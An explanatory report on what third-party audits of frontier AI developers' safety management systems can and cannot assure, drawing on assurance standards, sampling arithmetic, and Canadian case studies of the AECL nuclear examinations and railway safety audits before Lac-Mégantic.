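# What third-party audits of AI developers' safety management can assure

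## What an audit opinion on a safety process means

In a third-party audit, an independent body examines an organisation against stated criteria and reports its conclusion. The most familiar kind is the financial audit, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's accounts. Auditors also give opinions on processes, such as how a railway manages hazards or how a government department protects its computers. Since 2025 researchers have proposed audits of this sort for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some developers have promised to undergo them, and Illinois has passed a law requiring the largest to do so every year.

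An audit of a developer's safety process examines its safety management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures, records and reviews by which the company tries to keep its models from causing severe harm. The audit is meant to determine whether those arrangements give reasonable assurance that the company will meet its safety objectives. It does not determine whether any particular model is safe, so an auditor can in good faith find the arrangements sound at a company whose next model turns out to be dangerous. How much a reader should rely on a favourable opinion depends on details that press releases rarely include, such as who chose the criteria and how many records the auditor examined.

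### The parts of an assurance engagement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for professional accountants worldwide. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the accounting profession's general standard for audits of anything other than past financial figures. The standard calls such an audit an assurance engagement, in which the auditor gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that raises other people's confidence in the matter examined. Assurance is the confidence that the auditor's work justifies.

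Every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the AI developer, answers for the thing being examined. The auditor examines it. The intended users will rely on the result, and might include a regulator, the developer's customers or the public. The developer may hire and pay the auditor and may be one of the intended users, but the IAASB does not allow it to be the only one.

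The auditor judges the subject against benchmarks called criteria. The IAASB requires these to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of the report's users, and reliable ones let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Vague expectations, such as a promise to take safety seriously, do not qualify, but a rule that every model must pass a specified test before release could.

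The obvious source of criteria for auditing an AI developer is its own safety framework, the published rules it uses to assess severe risks and decide which safeguards a model needs. The company then supplies the benchmark for its own audit. The IAASB permits criteria written for one engagement as long as the resulting report does not mislead its users, and it considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if those users helped choose the criteria. Criteria set by law are presumed suitable. Criteria that are too loose for an audit with a high level of assurance are also too loose for one with a lower level.

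An audit's scope sets the subject the auditor will report on, the records to examine, and the period and locations to cover, according to the *ISSAI 3000 Performance Audit Standard* (2019) from INTOSAI, the international body of national audit offices. A company can choose a scope that excludes its poor results. The IAASB gives the example of a company that asks an auditor to report on its environmentally beneficial programmes, and advises the auditor to consider whether the company has more significant programmes with worse results that it is not reporting on. An AI developer could likewise submit its checks before public release for audit and leave out the models that only its own staff use.

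An auditor learns more by watching a control in use than by asking a manager about it, and a record written at the time is usually more reliable than a later recollection. Collecting more evidence may not make up for its poor quality. If the company withholds something the auditor needs, and no other procedure can fill the gap, the auditor faces a scope limitation and must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. The IAASB also bars auditors from switching to the lower level of assurance on the grounds that they cannot get enough evidence for the higher one.

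Few accountants can judge a test of dangerous capabilities in an AI model, so auditors of frontier developers will rely on outside specialists. The auditor may use the specialists' findings but keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended the requirements on external experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

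An audit opinion gives either reasonable or limited assurance. The IAASB defines both levels by engagement risk, which is the risk that the auditor expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the information examined is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a greater risk, but the work must still increase users' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential. Limited assurance therefore ranges from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable assurance.

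An auditor giving limited assurance does less work than one giving reasonable assurance. The auditor may rely mostly on questions to staff and comparisons of summary figures, select fewer items, and do little or no testing of controls. The wording of the opinion also differs. A reasonable assurance opinion is positive, and the IAASB's model reads "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." A limited assurance conclusion is negative. The auditor reports that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach of the law. A hurried reader can mistake one for the other. Because the negative conclusion is only as strong as the work behind it, the auditor must describe that work in the report and state that the assurance is substantially lower.

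Auditors can also depart from a clean opinion. If a problem is serious but confined, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which is favourable "except for" the matter described. If the problem is pervasive, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. If the auditor could not get the evidence and thinks the gap might conceal a pervasive problem, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which states that they give no opinion.

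Even reasonable assurance is not certainty. The IAASB lists several causes, including selective testing, the inherent limits of internal controls, the auditor's reliance on judgement, and evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. Reasonable assurance also does not stand for a percentage, such as "95% sure", because the IAASB holds that the level of assurance does not ordinarily lend itself to quantification.

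Canada has a separate standard, CSAE 3001, for cases in which the auditor evaluates the subject directly instead of checking a claim by management. According to *CSAE 3001, Direct Engagements*, a summary on the accounting reference site IAS Plus, the standard applies to reports dated from 30 June 2017. It has the same two levels of assurance as ISAE 3000, but the auditor looks for a "significant deviation" rather than a material misstatement in management's claim. The standard, as quoted in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *4020 Risk Assessment* (2020), uses this term for cases in which the organisation's practice itself falls short of the criteria. A positive opinion under CSAE 3001 is therefore a judgement about the practice, and a negative-form opinion reports that the auditor found no significant deviation.

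In a process audit, the words "reasonable assurance" can apply at two levels. Canadian law requires state-owned corporations to keep systems that give reasonable assurance of certain objectives. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *What to Expect* (2010) explains that the auditor in a special examination seeks "reasonable, but not absolute, assurance" that those systems have no significant deficiencies. A clean opinion therefore expresses high confidence in systems that themselves offer high confidence, but the auditor could still miss a significant deficiency, and systems without one could still fail to meet their objectives.

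### Attestation, value-for-money audit and certification

People use "audit" for several exercises that answer different questions. In an attestation engagement, management makes a claim and the auditor checks it. According to the *Practitioner Alert* from CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, the choice of standard for a compliance audit depends on whether management will prepare a statement that it has complied. If it will, the auditor attests to that statement; otherwise, the auditor examines compliance directly.

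A company that chooses what to claim can claim little and still receive a clean opinion. It can even receive one after breaking its own rules, if management admits this accurately and in full and the terms of the engagement require the auditor to give an opinion on management's statement. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor then gives a clean opinion because the statement is true, and adds a paragraph that draws attention to the admission. A reader who saw only that the opinion was clean would wrongly conclude that the company had followed its rules.

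Value-for-money audit, also called performance audit, comes from the public sector. INTOSAI defines it as an independent examination of whether government activities follow the principles of economy, efficiency and effectiveness, and whether there is room for improvement. In INTOSAI's *ISSAI 300*, economy means minimising the cost of resources. Effectiveness, roughly whether an activity achieves its purpose, is the principle closest to safety. The auditor must discuss the criteria with the organisation but has final responsibility for choosing them. This differs from an AI audit that tests a company against its own framework. A performance auditor can ask whether the rules are good enough, which is outside the scope of an audit that only checks compliance.

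Performance auditors do not always end with a standard-worded opinion. INTOSAI expects them to convey assurance by explaining how their criteria and findings led to their conclusions. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada, however, decided in 2003 to conduct its performance audits as assurance engagements (*1011 CPA Canada Standards in the Context of a Direct Engagement*), so they fall under both traditions.

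To certify a management system, a certification body compares the organisation's policies, roles and records with the requirements of a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, and issues a certificate if the system conforms. Outsiders often see the certificate but not the findings behind it. Under ISAE 3000, by contrast, an auditor who uses a symbol to convey a conclusion must also make the written report readily available.

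### Design, existence, operation and outcome

An opinion on a safety process can cover four things, which people often confuse. In one hypothetical but plausible control, before a developer releases a model, a team tests whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, and a named officer blocks the release if the score passes a threshold.

The control is well designed if following its rule exactly would stop the models it should stop. To judge this, the auditor needs to know whether the test measures the right ability and whether the threshold is set at a sensible level.

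A well-designed control may exist only on paper. The auditor therefore checks that the company has put it into practice, meaning that there is a team, it has the test, and the officer has the power to refuse. The IAASB does not let an auditor seeking reasonable assurance check this only by asking the staff responsible.

Operating effectiveness means that the control worked as designed throughout the period. One good example does not establish this, so the auditor has to look at releases from across the period, including any that the company rushed out ahead of a rival. The IAASB notes that assurance over a period is generally harder to obtain than assurance about a single date. Its rules on testing design, implementation and operation concern the controls behind a company's reported information, but the same steps apply when the controls themselves are the subject of the audit. Canada's Office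 of the Auditor General, for instance, checks both that systems are well designed and that they work as intended.

The outcome is the result all this is meant to achieve, which in the example is that nobody builds a weapon with the help of a released model.

Assurance about a control's design, existence and operation does not guarantee that the control will prevent harm. Suppose a test catches nine in ten dangerous models, and the company runs it every time. Its operating effectiveness is perfect, but one in ten dangerous models still gets through. A design review might expose this weakness, but only if someone knows the detection rate, and perhaps nobody does for a new kind of model. Harm could also occur in ways the test does not address, such as thieves copying the model before release or a customer using it for a cyberattack. The requirement that audit criteria be complete is the formal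 protection against such gaps, but it works only for risks that someone has thought of.

A conclusion about a process ordinarily does not extend beyond the period examined. The IAASB gives two reasons for this limit. Conditions may change so that the controls no longer suffice, and people may follow the controls less closely. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada also warns of an unavoidable risk that even a properly performed examination will miss deficiencies, particularly those that people conceal through collusion.

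INTOSAI allows auditors to take a result-oriented approach, assessing whether the organisation achieved its objectives, or a system-oriented approach, examining whether its management systems function properly. The result-oriented approach is easiest when the desired outcome is clearly stated, but it suits catastrophe badly even though "no catastrophe" is a very clear objective. If a careless company would have a disaster once in fifty years, a year without one is almost no evidence of whether a company is careful. An auditor can, however, inspect the process and find that a release test is missing or that staff routinely skip it. Either finding is a real reason to worry well before any harm occurs, and a clean audit removes that reason.

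### What a clean sample supports

Auditors usually inspect only a sample of records and draw conclusions about the rest. Simple arithmetic gives the limits of what they can infer.

Suppose a control fails on a fraction p of the occasions when it should work, and the auditor draws n occasions at random from a very large number. The chance that any one of them is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The auditor finds no failures and wants to know how high p could be before such a result became surprising. By convention "surprising" means a chance of 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

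p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were at or above this bound, a sample with no failures would occur at most one time in twenty. The bound does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below it.

| Items sampled, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
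| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |
| 29,956 | just under 0.01% |

When the auditor finds no failures, the bound on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by n for all but the smallest samples, so a claim ten times stricter needs about ten times as many items. If the auditor finds one failure, supporting a claim of "below 5%" takes 93 items instead of 59.

A sample of 59 is manageable to check, and knowing that a failure rate is below 5% is useful for many purposes, but it is nearly worthless for rare and severe failures. Suppose an automatic filter has to stop a million dangerous requests a year. An auditor who checks 2,995 of them and finds that the filter stopped every one can support the claim that its failure rate is below 0.1%. The filter could still miss almost a thousand requests a year, which is too many if one miss could be catastrophic.

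Decisions to release a model pose the opposite difficulty because there are so few of them. An auditor who checks all ten of a company's releases in a year has no sampling error about those ten. But ten clean releases are still compatible with the company's process having a failure rate of about one in four in general. Even a diligent auditor cannot find 2,995 releases to inspect, so confidence about very rare failures has to come from other evidence, such as analysis of the design or deliberate attempts to defeat the control.

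The formula also makes assumptions that a real audit can easily break. The auditor must choose the items at random. If the company picks the files, the bound no longer holds, however many files there are. An auditor may instead go straight to the riskiest cases, which can be a better way to find failures, but a clean result then doesn't support a percentage for the whole set. Failures must also occur independently. If they all occur in one rushed week before a launch, a sample of 59 items spread evenly over the year will include about one from that week.

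Finally, the auditor must be able to recognise a failure when they see one. An auditor who spots only half of the failures has to double the bound, so 59 items that appear clean support only "below 10%". In a financial audit a missing signature is usually easy to see, but the file on a capability test can be complete, signed and dated even though the test could never have revealed the dangerous ability. An auditor who cannot tell that file from a good one will miss this kind of failure however many files they sample.

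## Canada's audit of its nuclear corporation before the 2007 reactor shutdown

In October 2005 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, brought a new backup power system into service at its research reactor in Chalk River, Ontario. Staff certified that the work was complete, although two of the reactor's main cooling pumps were not connected to the new system. About a year later the federal Auditor General's staff began a seven-month examination of AECL's management. In September 2007 they reported a serious weakness unrelated to the pumps. Two months later the nuclear regulator noticed the missing connection, and the reactor stayed shut for four weeks.

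### The special examination

Canadians call a state-owned company of this kind a Crown corporation. The Financial Administration Act sets three objectives for almost all Crown corporations: to safeguard and control their assets, manage their resources economically and efficiently, and carry out their operations effectively. In a special examination, auditors assess whether a corporation's systems give reasonable assurance of meeting these objectives. Safety is not one of them, although a company can hardly run a reactor effectively without it.

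The auditors cannot examine everything a corporation does, so they first choose the systems they consider essential. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, they look at the risks in the corporation's mandate and business, and return to weaknesses from the previous examination. They then set the criteria, using the Office's standard ones for functions that most corporations share and writing others after consulting the corporation and studying good practice elsewhere. The auditors take the plan to the board's audit committee, which usually votes to accept it, but they do not need its formal acceptance. They are also entitled to any information they consider relevant, including legally privileged documents.

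The opinion is unqualified if the auditors find no significant deficiencies and qualified if they find one or more. In rare cases it is adverse, meaning they found no reasonable assurance that the systems achieve the statutory objectives. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Special Examinations of Crown Corporations* (2015), 8 of the 36 examinations reported since 2008 found significant deficiencies. The auditors can report a deficiency as significant even if the corporation has started to correct it, because a plan to fix a deficiency doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed.

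In 2007 the law required a special examination at least once every five years. The auditors reported to the board of directors, which decided whether and when to publish, though most corporations had posted their reports online since 2004. By 2010 the law required an examination only once every ten years, although the cabinet, the responsible minister, the board or the Auditor General can call for an earlier one. The board must now send the report to the minister and the President of the Treasury Board within 30 days and publish it within 60.

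### The 2007 examination

The auditors did their fieldwork at Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) from September 2006 to March 2007, according to *Evidence of meeting #11 for Natural Resources*, a parliamentary hearing transcript on openparliament.ca. Sheila Fraser, then Auditor General, described the results to the Natural Resources committee in January 2008, in an opening statement also available on openparliament.ca. Her office presented its report to AECL's board on 5 September 2007, and she sent a copy to the Minister of Natural Resources on 25 September. AECL posted the report on its website on 9 January 2008, after the reactor had shut down and restarted.

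The examination covered governance, risk management, research and development, product and service management, and environmental practices. Fraser's staff found one significant deficiency, made up of three unresolved strategic challenges. All three needed long-term funding, and together they could prevent AECL from achieving its mandate.

One was the replacement of the National Research Universal (NRU) reactor as a source of medical isotopes, the radioactive materials that hospitals use for scans and treatment. In 1996 AECL began a project to build two new reactors, called MAPLE, and a processing plant. It originally planned to start producing isotopes there by the end of 2000. In 2007 it still had technical problems to solve, and expected to bring the first reactor into service in October 2008 and the second a year later. Fraser said the project needed significant further investment but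 gave no figure.

AECL was also developing a new generation of its CANDU power reactor and expected to spend another $400 million to complete the design. The regulator had stopped offering early licensing assessments, which would have helped AECL sell the reactor, because it was short of specialists.

The remaining challenge was the ageing Chalk River site. AECL estimated that it would have to spend about $600 million more there over five years, or $850 million over ten, and nobody had identified a source for the money. The extra spending was needed to correct breaches of fire and building codes and to deal with licensing, health, safety and security problems.

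Fraser attributed much of this to the government, which had no clear strategy for nuclear energy and had repeatedly failed to approve AECL's corporate plans. In 2002 her office had reported that AECL had gone seven years without an approved plan. The office had raised some of the same problems in its first report on the company, in 1988.

The NRU reactor was about 50 years old and produced more than two-thirds of the world's medical isotopes, according to Electricity Forum's *Report slams AECL and nuclear regulator*. With the MAPLE reactors years late, any long stoppage would cause a shortage. The auditors had explained why a shutdown would do so much damage, but they had no warning that one was coming.

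That was partly because the auditors had excluded everything within the mandate of the regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. They did not technically assess the safety and security of AECL's research facilities or its handling of waste, nor did they assess the technical design of its products. Fraser told the committee that, apart from the need to replace the reactor, her report contained nothing that could be linked to the shutdown. She added that nobody had told her staff about any regulatory compliance problem in the operation of the NRU reactor.

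The exclusion seemed reasonable, since the Commission had nuclear specialists and an office at Chalk River, and a second inspection by accountants would have added little. But the auditors' opinion therefore did not cover nuclear safety, and anyone who wanted assurance about it had to rely on the regulator doing its job. An audit of an AI developer that left out the technical quality of its safety tests would have the same gap, and no licensing regulator would have inspectors on site to cover it.

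The auditors reported on one link between the company and its regulator, the monthly meetings they held to discuss regulatory matters and licence breaches. Fraser confirmed to the committee that these meetings took place and had minutes, and she agreed that one would have expected a problem of this kind to come up there. But minutes do not prove that the participants raised the important problems and resolved them.

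### How the pumps stayed unconnected

After the shutdown, AECL and the Commission jointly commissioned a review from the consultancy Talisman International. *Atomic Energy of Canada Limited National Research Universal Reactor Safety System Upgrades* (2008) traces the problem to 1992, when AECL proposed seven safety upgrades for the reactor. One was an emergency power supply that could survive hazards such as earthquakes and fires. It would serve the other six upgrades and two of the pumps that cool the reactor's core with heavy water. In 1993 AECL estimated that the new supply would make core damage 60 to 500 times less frequent in four kinds of power failure. It expected to finish the upgrades by 1995 or 1996.

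AECL was still working on the upgrades in November 2005, when the Commission renewed the reactor's licence for a few months. The new licence required AECL to demonstrate by 31 December that "all 7 NRU upgrades are fully operational", but it did not define the upgrades or "fully operational". At the hearing, a Commission member asked whether everyone understood the requirement the same way. AECL and the Commission's staff both assured her that they did.

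They did not. Earlier that year the reactor's managers had decided to treat the pump connections as separate from the required upgrades. AECL's own project plan and its submissions to the regulator still included the connections, and Talisman found no document that explained the decision. The connections needed new motor starters that could withstand an earthquake, and AECL had struggled to find and test them. The operators also trusted the existing power supplies. They thought a severe earthquake was very unlikely and worried that the new equipment would introduce faults of its own.

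AECL's records came to match the managers' view. Its tracking system listed the motor starters under an environmental programme, as having no regulatory importance, and showed the upgrades as fully operational from October 2005. Staff signed the completion certificates without listing any exceptions, and the drawings showed the whole modification as finished. On 23 December AECL told the Commission in writing that all seven upgrades were fully operational.

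The Commission's inspectors then examined the emergency power supply and reported 85 findings in April 2006, including that AECL had not finished testing the pumps' new starters. Some inspectors knew that the pumps were not connected to the supply, but the team did not classify this as a breach of the licence or single it out for action. AECL told the Commission's staff in March and June that the pumps were still unconnected, but continued to describe the upgrades as fully operational. Nobody told the commissioners, who renewed the licence for 63 months in July 2006, relying in part on the "recently completed safety upgrades".

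On 5 November 2007 the Commission's site inspector found a statement in an operating manual that the pumps were not connected, and AECL confirmed it two days later. AECL's engineers concluded that the reactor still had adequate safety margins. The Commission's staff questioned the depth of that analysis and thought the reactor was running outside the terms on which it had been licensed. On 18 November AECL shut the reactor down for four days of planned maintenance, then kept it shut while trying to connect the pumps or get permission to run with only one connected. In mid-December Parliament passed a law allowing the reactor to run for 120 days, and AECL restarted it on 16 December. Dalton reported in *‘Lessons Learned’ Report Into NRU Shutdown Outlines 15 Recommendations* (2008) that the Commission's president, Linda Keen, lost her post the following month.

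No accident occurred, and AECL and the regulator disagreed about how much danger there had been. But for almost two years, AECL ran a reactor without a protection that it had promised and that the commissioners believed was in place.

### Could a management audit have found it?

Most of the failures were in management. Talisman International concluded that both organisations relied on their experts' judgement where they should have had formal processes. AECL had changed the scope of a safety project without a review, certified unfinished work and lost track of a commitment to its regulator. A management auditor can test for all of these. There were only seven upgrades, so the auditor could have checked every one rather than a sample, comparing the list of promised work with the completion certificate and asking for the test results.

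The evidence existed by December 2006, midway through the auditors' fieldwork, when AECL produced a report on the testing of the emergency power supply. The report listed two test procedures as outstanding, both for the pumps' new starters, but still described the system as fully operational. Fraser told the committee that the problem arose after the period her staff had examined. This was true of the shutdown and the licensing dispute, but AECL had left the pumps unconnected throughout the period the auditors examined.

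Earlier reviews had also found signs of the same habits. In 2002 Fraser's office judged AECL's quality assurance to be a significant deficiency, mainly because staff applied it inconsistently. Electricity Forum's *Oldest reactor alarms watchdog*, a press article apparently from 2005, describes an internal AECL inquiry that blamed an incident at the reactor on complacency, putting speed ahead of procedure, and misplaced reliance on individual judgement. Fraser later said that project management and some quality controls had improved by 2007. That may well be true, but Talisman's findings suggest that the improvement had not reached the NRU upgrades.

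The best reason to doubt that an audit would have helped is that the Commission's inspectors, who had nuclear training and were examining this system, recorded the unfinished tests without treating them as serious. An accountant who saw that some motor starters were awaiting tests could easily have done the same. To see why the tests mattered, the auditor would have had to know that the starters belonged to pumps that cooled the core and that AECL had promised to protect those pumps against earthquakes.

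The licence condition would also have made a poor audit criterion. An auditor who used the original project plan to decide what the upgrades included would have found that AECL had failed to comply, but one who accepted the managers' definition would have found that it had.

An audit that covered AECL's safety commitments would probably have found the mismatch in the records, but the auditors would have needed a nuclear engineer to recognise its importance. In June 2008, answering MPs' questions about the MAPLE reactors, Fraser said that her office did not have the expertise to assess AECL's technical problems and relied on specialists and the Commission, according to the Standing Committee on Natural Resources' *Evidence* (2008). AECL's experts had told her staff in March 2007 that they were confident of solving the technical problems. By the time of the hearing, AECL and the government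 had abandoned the project. The auditors had correctly reported the delays and the need for money, but could not judge for themselves whether the reactors would ever work.

Her office could have sought that expertise elsewhere. Its later guide allows auditors to consult outside advisers on which areas to examine, which criteria to use and how serious the findings are. For the NRU upgrades, an engineer could have identified the most important commitments, and the auditors could have checked each one in AECL's letters to the regulator against the equipment itself. They would also have had to examine the area they had left to the Commission. Even then they would have missed the regulator's part in the problem, because a special examination covers only the corporation.

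The three statutory objectives do not prevent auditors from examining safety management. In 2014 the Office of the Auditor General of Canada included health and safety in its special examination of the Royal Canadian Mint. It found that the Mint had yet to provide guidance and training on radiation safety. The auditors still gave the Mint a clean opinion because they did not consider this or any other weakness a significant deficiency. Readers had to consult the findings as well as the opinion to learn about the weakness in radiation safety.

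### The 2017 examination

The next special examination of AECL came a decade later. By then, the government had turned AECL from an operator with about 3,400 employees into an owner with about 40, which paid a private company to run its sites. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report of the Auditor General of Canada to the Board of Directors* (2017) covers AECL's corporate management and its management of its contract with that company between April 2016 and January 2017.

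The auditors found one significant deficiency, in the renewal of the board. Every director was serving on an interim basis, the board was short of members, and AECL had no permanent chief executive while it was planning for the next ten years. The cabinet makes these appointments, so AECL could not correct the problem itself. The auditors concluded that, apart from this deficiency, the systems they examined gave the reasonable assurance that the law requires.

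The auditors also reported several lesser weaknesses. The board had no systematic way to monitor the risks in the company's risk register, and it had not held the public meetings required by law since 2009. Only one person on the team overseeing the contractor had worked with this kind of arrangement before. In the 2016–17 financial year, that team was responsible for about $866 million in contract costs.

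As in 2007, the significant deficiency concerned the company's direction and depended on government decisions. Finding it required knowledge of corporate governance, which the Office had, but not of nuclear engineering. The NRU reactor was still running and was due to close in March 2018, but the contractor, rather than AECL, now ran the site and held the nuclear licence. The auditors examined only how well AECL supervised the contractor.

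## Audits of railway safety management systems in Canada

Transport Canada, the federal transport department, audits how railway companies manage safety. In 2013 and 2021, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada audited how well the department did this, whereas at AECL the Office's staff left safety to the nuclear regulator. Neither railway audit gave an opinion on whether any railway was safe.

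### What a railway must have

Canada has required federal railways to run safety management systems since March 2001. The original regulations listed twelve components, according to *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, an independent investigator of transport accidents. A company needed a safety policy with yearly targets, clear responsibilities and a way of involving employees. It had to identify the rules that applied to it and show that it followed them. It also had to look for hazards, including those from major changes to its operations, then assess and control the risks. The remaining components covered accident investigation, training and supervision, safety data, internal audits, follow-up of corrective action, and documents describing the whole system.

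These duties came on top of detailed rules for track, equipment and crews, which inspectors continued to enforce. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Oversight of Rail Safety*, Louis Lévesque, the department's most senior official, explained to MPs that inspection was not enough because "we will never have enough people to look everywhere all the time". An inspector who finds a defective rail can have it repaired, while an auditor can ask why the company's own staff had not found it. The answer may apply to hundreds of miles of track that no inspector will visit that year.

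Transport Canada checked a railway's system in three stages. It first confirmed that the company had submitted the required documents. In a "pre-audit", it then checked that the company had established the minimum processes. Finally, in a "verification audit", it examined whether the company used those processes and whether they worked. But the department set no minimum frequency for verification audits, so a railway could pass the first two stages and then wait years for anyone to test its system in use. An audit also did not have to cover all twelve components of the system.

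The department's powers were also weaker than they looked. It could prosecute a railway for breaching the regulations, but its policy was not to prosecute for deficiencies in a system that the railway had implemented. The minister could order corrections if a deficiency threatened safety. In Ontario, auditors found that one operator, Rail America, was not completing its risk assessments or internal audits. Officials began preparing an order in 2007 and gave up in 2012, saying they could require a railway to develop adequate processes but not to follow them. A law that required AI developers only to write a safety framework would likewise leave its regulator unable to make them follow it.

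### The 2013 audit

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Oversight of rail safety* (2013) examined Transport Canada's regulations, oversight, staffing and quality assurance. The department had decided it needed to audit each of the 31 federal railways once every three years. In the three years to March 2012, it completed or substantially completed 14 audits, which the Auditor General's office put at 26% of the department's minimum.

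It is unclear how that percentage was calculated, since 14 is 45% of 31. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities' *TRAN Committee Meeting* (2013), Michael Ferguson, then Auditor General, told MPs he thought the audits had covered eight of the 31 railways, which is 26%. The shortfall was large on either count. Ferguson also confirmed at a hearing, transcribed on openparliament.ca, that the department had not audited the passenger railway VIA Rail in those three years, although it would have inspected it.

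The audits that did take place dealt with specific, known problems instead of whole safety management systems. The reports stated whether a system met the regulations but did not assess whether the company had put it into effect. Inspectors almost never checked whether railways had made the corrections they promised. Transport Canada had estimated that it needed 20 qualified auditors, but it had 10. It still mainly did inspections, carrying out more than 20,000 in 2011–12, and it set their number using a method that dated from 1994.

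Ferguson concluded that Transport Canada did not have the assurance it needed that railways had adequate and effective safety management systems. The systems might have been excellent, but the department lacked the evidence to tell.

The day before the report came out, an MP asked how many federal railways the department had audited, and its head of rail safety replied "pretty much all of them, several times". That may have been true over the twelve years since the regulations began, but it was misleading about recent practice. Another official said the original plan had probably called for more audits than necessary. Ferguson answered that his staff had seen no analysis supporting a lower number.

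But his staff had not assessed whether the three-year plan was reasonable. They compared the department with its own target, so a less ambitious target would have produced a better score for the same work. By April 2014 Transport Canada was planning to move to a five-year cycle, on the grounds that the number of railways it oversaw had more than doubled and that regular inspections already provided much information.

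The auditors finished their work on 28 June 2013, eight days before the accident at Lac-Mégantic, and published it in November. Ferguson told MPs that his office had not investigated the accident and drew no causal link between its findings and any accident.

### Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) engineer working alone parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. He applied seven hand brakes, but the rules of MMA, a regional company, required at least nine. The train needed between 17 and 26, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. He also tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train.

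Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut down its engine, which had been supplying air to the brakes. The air slowly leaked away. At about one in the morning the train rolled towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, seven miles downhill, where it derailed at 65 miles an hour. The oil exploded and burned, killing 47 people.

MMA had a manual that explained how the company would comply with each of the twelve components. The manual listed "unintended movements" of trains as a risk. To control it, the company would test whether employees followed the operating rules, keep their training current, review its procedures and evaluate its supervisors. In the manual, MMA also claimed to have an internal auditing system to check whether staff followed the safety management system and whether it was effective.

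The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reconstructed what the regulator had done to check these claims.

| Date | What Transport Canada examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | Whether MMA had submitted the required documents | It had |
| January 2003 | Whether MMA had the minimum processes | It did not, and sent a revised system in September |
| 2006–07 | Track | The audit did not cover the system's processes for track |
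| March 2010 | Part of the system, and rules on brakes and securing trains | MMA had not implemented the system |
| October 2012 | Accident and incident reporting | Four findings, on record-keeping and unreported incidents |

None of the 14 employees and managers the auditors interviewed in 2010 had ever seen the manual, and MMA had not translated it into French. The company said it had been waiting since 2003 for Transport Canada to approve the system, but Transport Canada did not approve such systems. MMA had never completed an internal audit and had no process for doing one. The first control the manual listed against runaway trains was testing whether employees followed the rules, but MMA's supervisors had no training in how to do this.

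That audit found the central problem three years before the disaster, but the follow-up failed. MMA promised to implement its safety management system fully by October 2010 and to carry out internal audits by August 2011. The lead auditor reviewed this plan, and under the department's procedure an acceptable plan was enough to close the findings. MMA corrected only some of them, and the department had not made anyone responsible for checking the rest.

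Officials audited MMA in 2012 because one of its trains had blocked a level crossing and they had learned of it from the media. They limited the audit to the parts of the safety management system related to reporting, so it did not cover risk assessment or internal audits. Risk assessment was a serious weakness at MMA. As crude oil traffic grew, the number of carloads of dangerous goods MMA handled in Canada rose by 280% between 2011 and 2012, but MMA never formally assessed the risks of this change, and no rule required it to tell the regulator about it.

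Inspectors repeatedly found improperly secured equipment, the hazard that would cause the disaster. In May 2009 they cited MMA for failing to secure parked equipment, a problem that dated back to badly secured cars at Nantes in 2005. In October 2011 they found 26 cars in one yard without proper hand brakes, and in May 2012 they found that a crew had left equipment without testing the brakes. MMA normally corrected each fault, but similar ones reappeared. A system audit is supposed to establish why faults recur, but the regional office did not ensure that anyone analysed the pattern. The Safety Board found that "unsafe practices persisted" as a result, in a passage reproduced in Elizabeth May's *Backgrounder* on the Canadian MP's website.

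It is impossible to know whether better audits would have prevented the accident. The Board identified 18 causes and contributing factors, including a cheap engine repair and wiring that stopped an automatic brake from applying. But the neglect in Quebec was avoidable. In New Brunswick, Transport Canada did a pre-audit of a regional railway in 2003 and seven more audits by 2013, and it used the later ones to check that the company had dealt with earlier findings. In Quebec, it oversaw four regional railways but carried out only three audits of whether their processes worked, and each audit covered only part of the safety management system.

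The Safety Board had itself accepted activity as progress. In 2009 it recommended that Transport Canada make Canadian National, the country's largest railway, manage risks as the railway's safety management system required. The department replied in 2011 that it had written guidelines, filled posts and begun training, and the Board rated this response "Fully Satisfactory" in February 2012. The Board then left railway safety management systems off that year's list of the most pressing safety problems.

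After the disaster, Wendy Tadros, chair of the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, said that Transport Canada had focused on whether companies had a safety management system, "not how they were using it and whether it ...", as quoted in AJOT's *Canada didn’t audit railway adequately before disaster*. The Board's *TSB Recommendation R14-05* called on the department to audit these systems thoroughly and often enough to confirm that their processes were effective and that railways had made the promised corrections. In October 2014, Transport Canada said it would implement the recommendation in full.

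### The 2021 follow-up

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* (2021) examines whether Transport Canada had acted on the Office's 2013 recommendations. It covers September 2018 to August 2020 and gives reasonable assurance, but only about the department's oversight.

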